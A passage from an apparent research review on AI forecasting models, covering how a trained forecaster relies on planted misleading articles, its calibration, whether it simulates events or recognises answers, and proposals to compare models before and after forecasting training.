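By contrast, the forecaster's reasoning usually disclosed when fake evidence had misled it. When Sarfati and colleagues added a misleading article written by another AI model, the forecaster relied on it and cited it on 81% of questions. It mentioned the article but was not swayed by it on 15%, and used it without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

Probes were better calibrated by ECE than this model's stated confidence, mostly because the model was overconfident when it stated high confidence. After training on outcomes, it was right 70% of the time when it stated about 93% confidence, and 44% of the time when it stated 75%.

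The model's stated confidence also generalized poorly to questions from Al Jazeera, which was not among its training sources. Its AUROC fell from 0.76 on the main test to 0.59, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. Two of the three outside question sets came without news passages, which may explain part of the drop.

### Recognition or simulation

The model's answer is mostly fixed once it has read the prompt, and it treats nearly any plausible article as true. These results fit the view that it recognises likely answers instead of simulating events. If it simulated what would follow from a parliamentary vote or an aid cut, reasoning before answering should improve its forecasts, and it should give less weight to reports that conflict with the simulation.

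But a network could use a world model without writing out the steps, because it processes the prompt through dozens of layers before it writes anything. Vafa and colleagues' taxi networks wrote only lists of turns, yet probes could usually recover the current intersection from their internal activity. In the forecasting model, probes at the end of the prompt already separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as its final stated confidence did.

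This reply shows only that a hidden world model is possible. Such early probes also work on trivia questions, which require no simulation. Removing an article doesn't settle the question either, because it changes the model's information about events rather than the events themselves. A better test would alter the model's internal representation of an event such as an aid cut. If the model represents the cut as a cause, this should change its forecasts of the consequences but not its estimates of what happened before the cut.

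GPT-5.6 Sol's predictions about interventions also improved when Li and colleagues had it write a small program to simulate the game and run it 50 times. The improvement was larger than with any other method they tried, but they tested this at only 30 points in the games, and weaker models benefited less or not at all. A model may therefore need a fairly good account of how a world works before writing a simulation of it helps.

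### The same model before and after training

None of these studies tests a model on interventions, causes or the link between evidence and reasoning both before and after forecasting training. Lee, Li, Chi, Wu and their colleagues tested only general models. Sarfati and colleagues tested trained forecasters and listed the original Qwen3-8B as a baseline, but their main results on removed articles, fake articles and immediate answers cover only the trained forecasters. So the forecasters' tendency to settle on an answer early could come from forecasting training or from Qwen3 itself.

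Further training on causal problems can improve a model's causal reasoning. In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026), a model with supervised training on such problems averaged 0.70 over seven types of calculation, compared with 0.55 for OpenAI's o3. The researchers tested that model on the kind of task it had practised, whereas advocates of forecasting training expect models to gain causal knowledge as a by-product of learning to forecast.

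Testing this expectation should be fairly easy, since some models exist in versions with and without forecasting training. Anyone can run both Qwen3-8B and its trained version, OpenForecaster. Mantic also has a trained version of gpt-oss-120b. The untrained version came last at ordinary forecasting in *CivWorldBench* and got 57% of effect directions right. If the trained version forecast the games better but still got 57%, its training would have improved prediction without improving its knowledge of causes. A rise towards the 76% that GPT-5.6 Sol reached with the manual would be the first direct evidence that practice at forecasting real events teaches a model something about interventions, and in a world that its training questions never mentioned.
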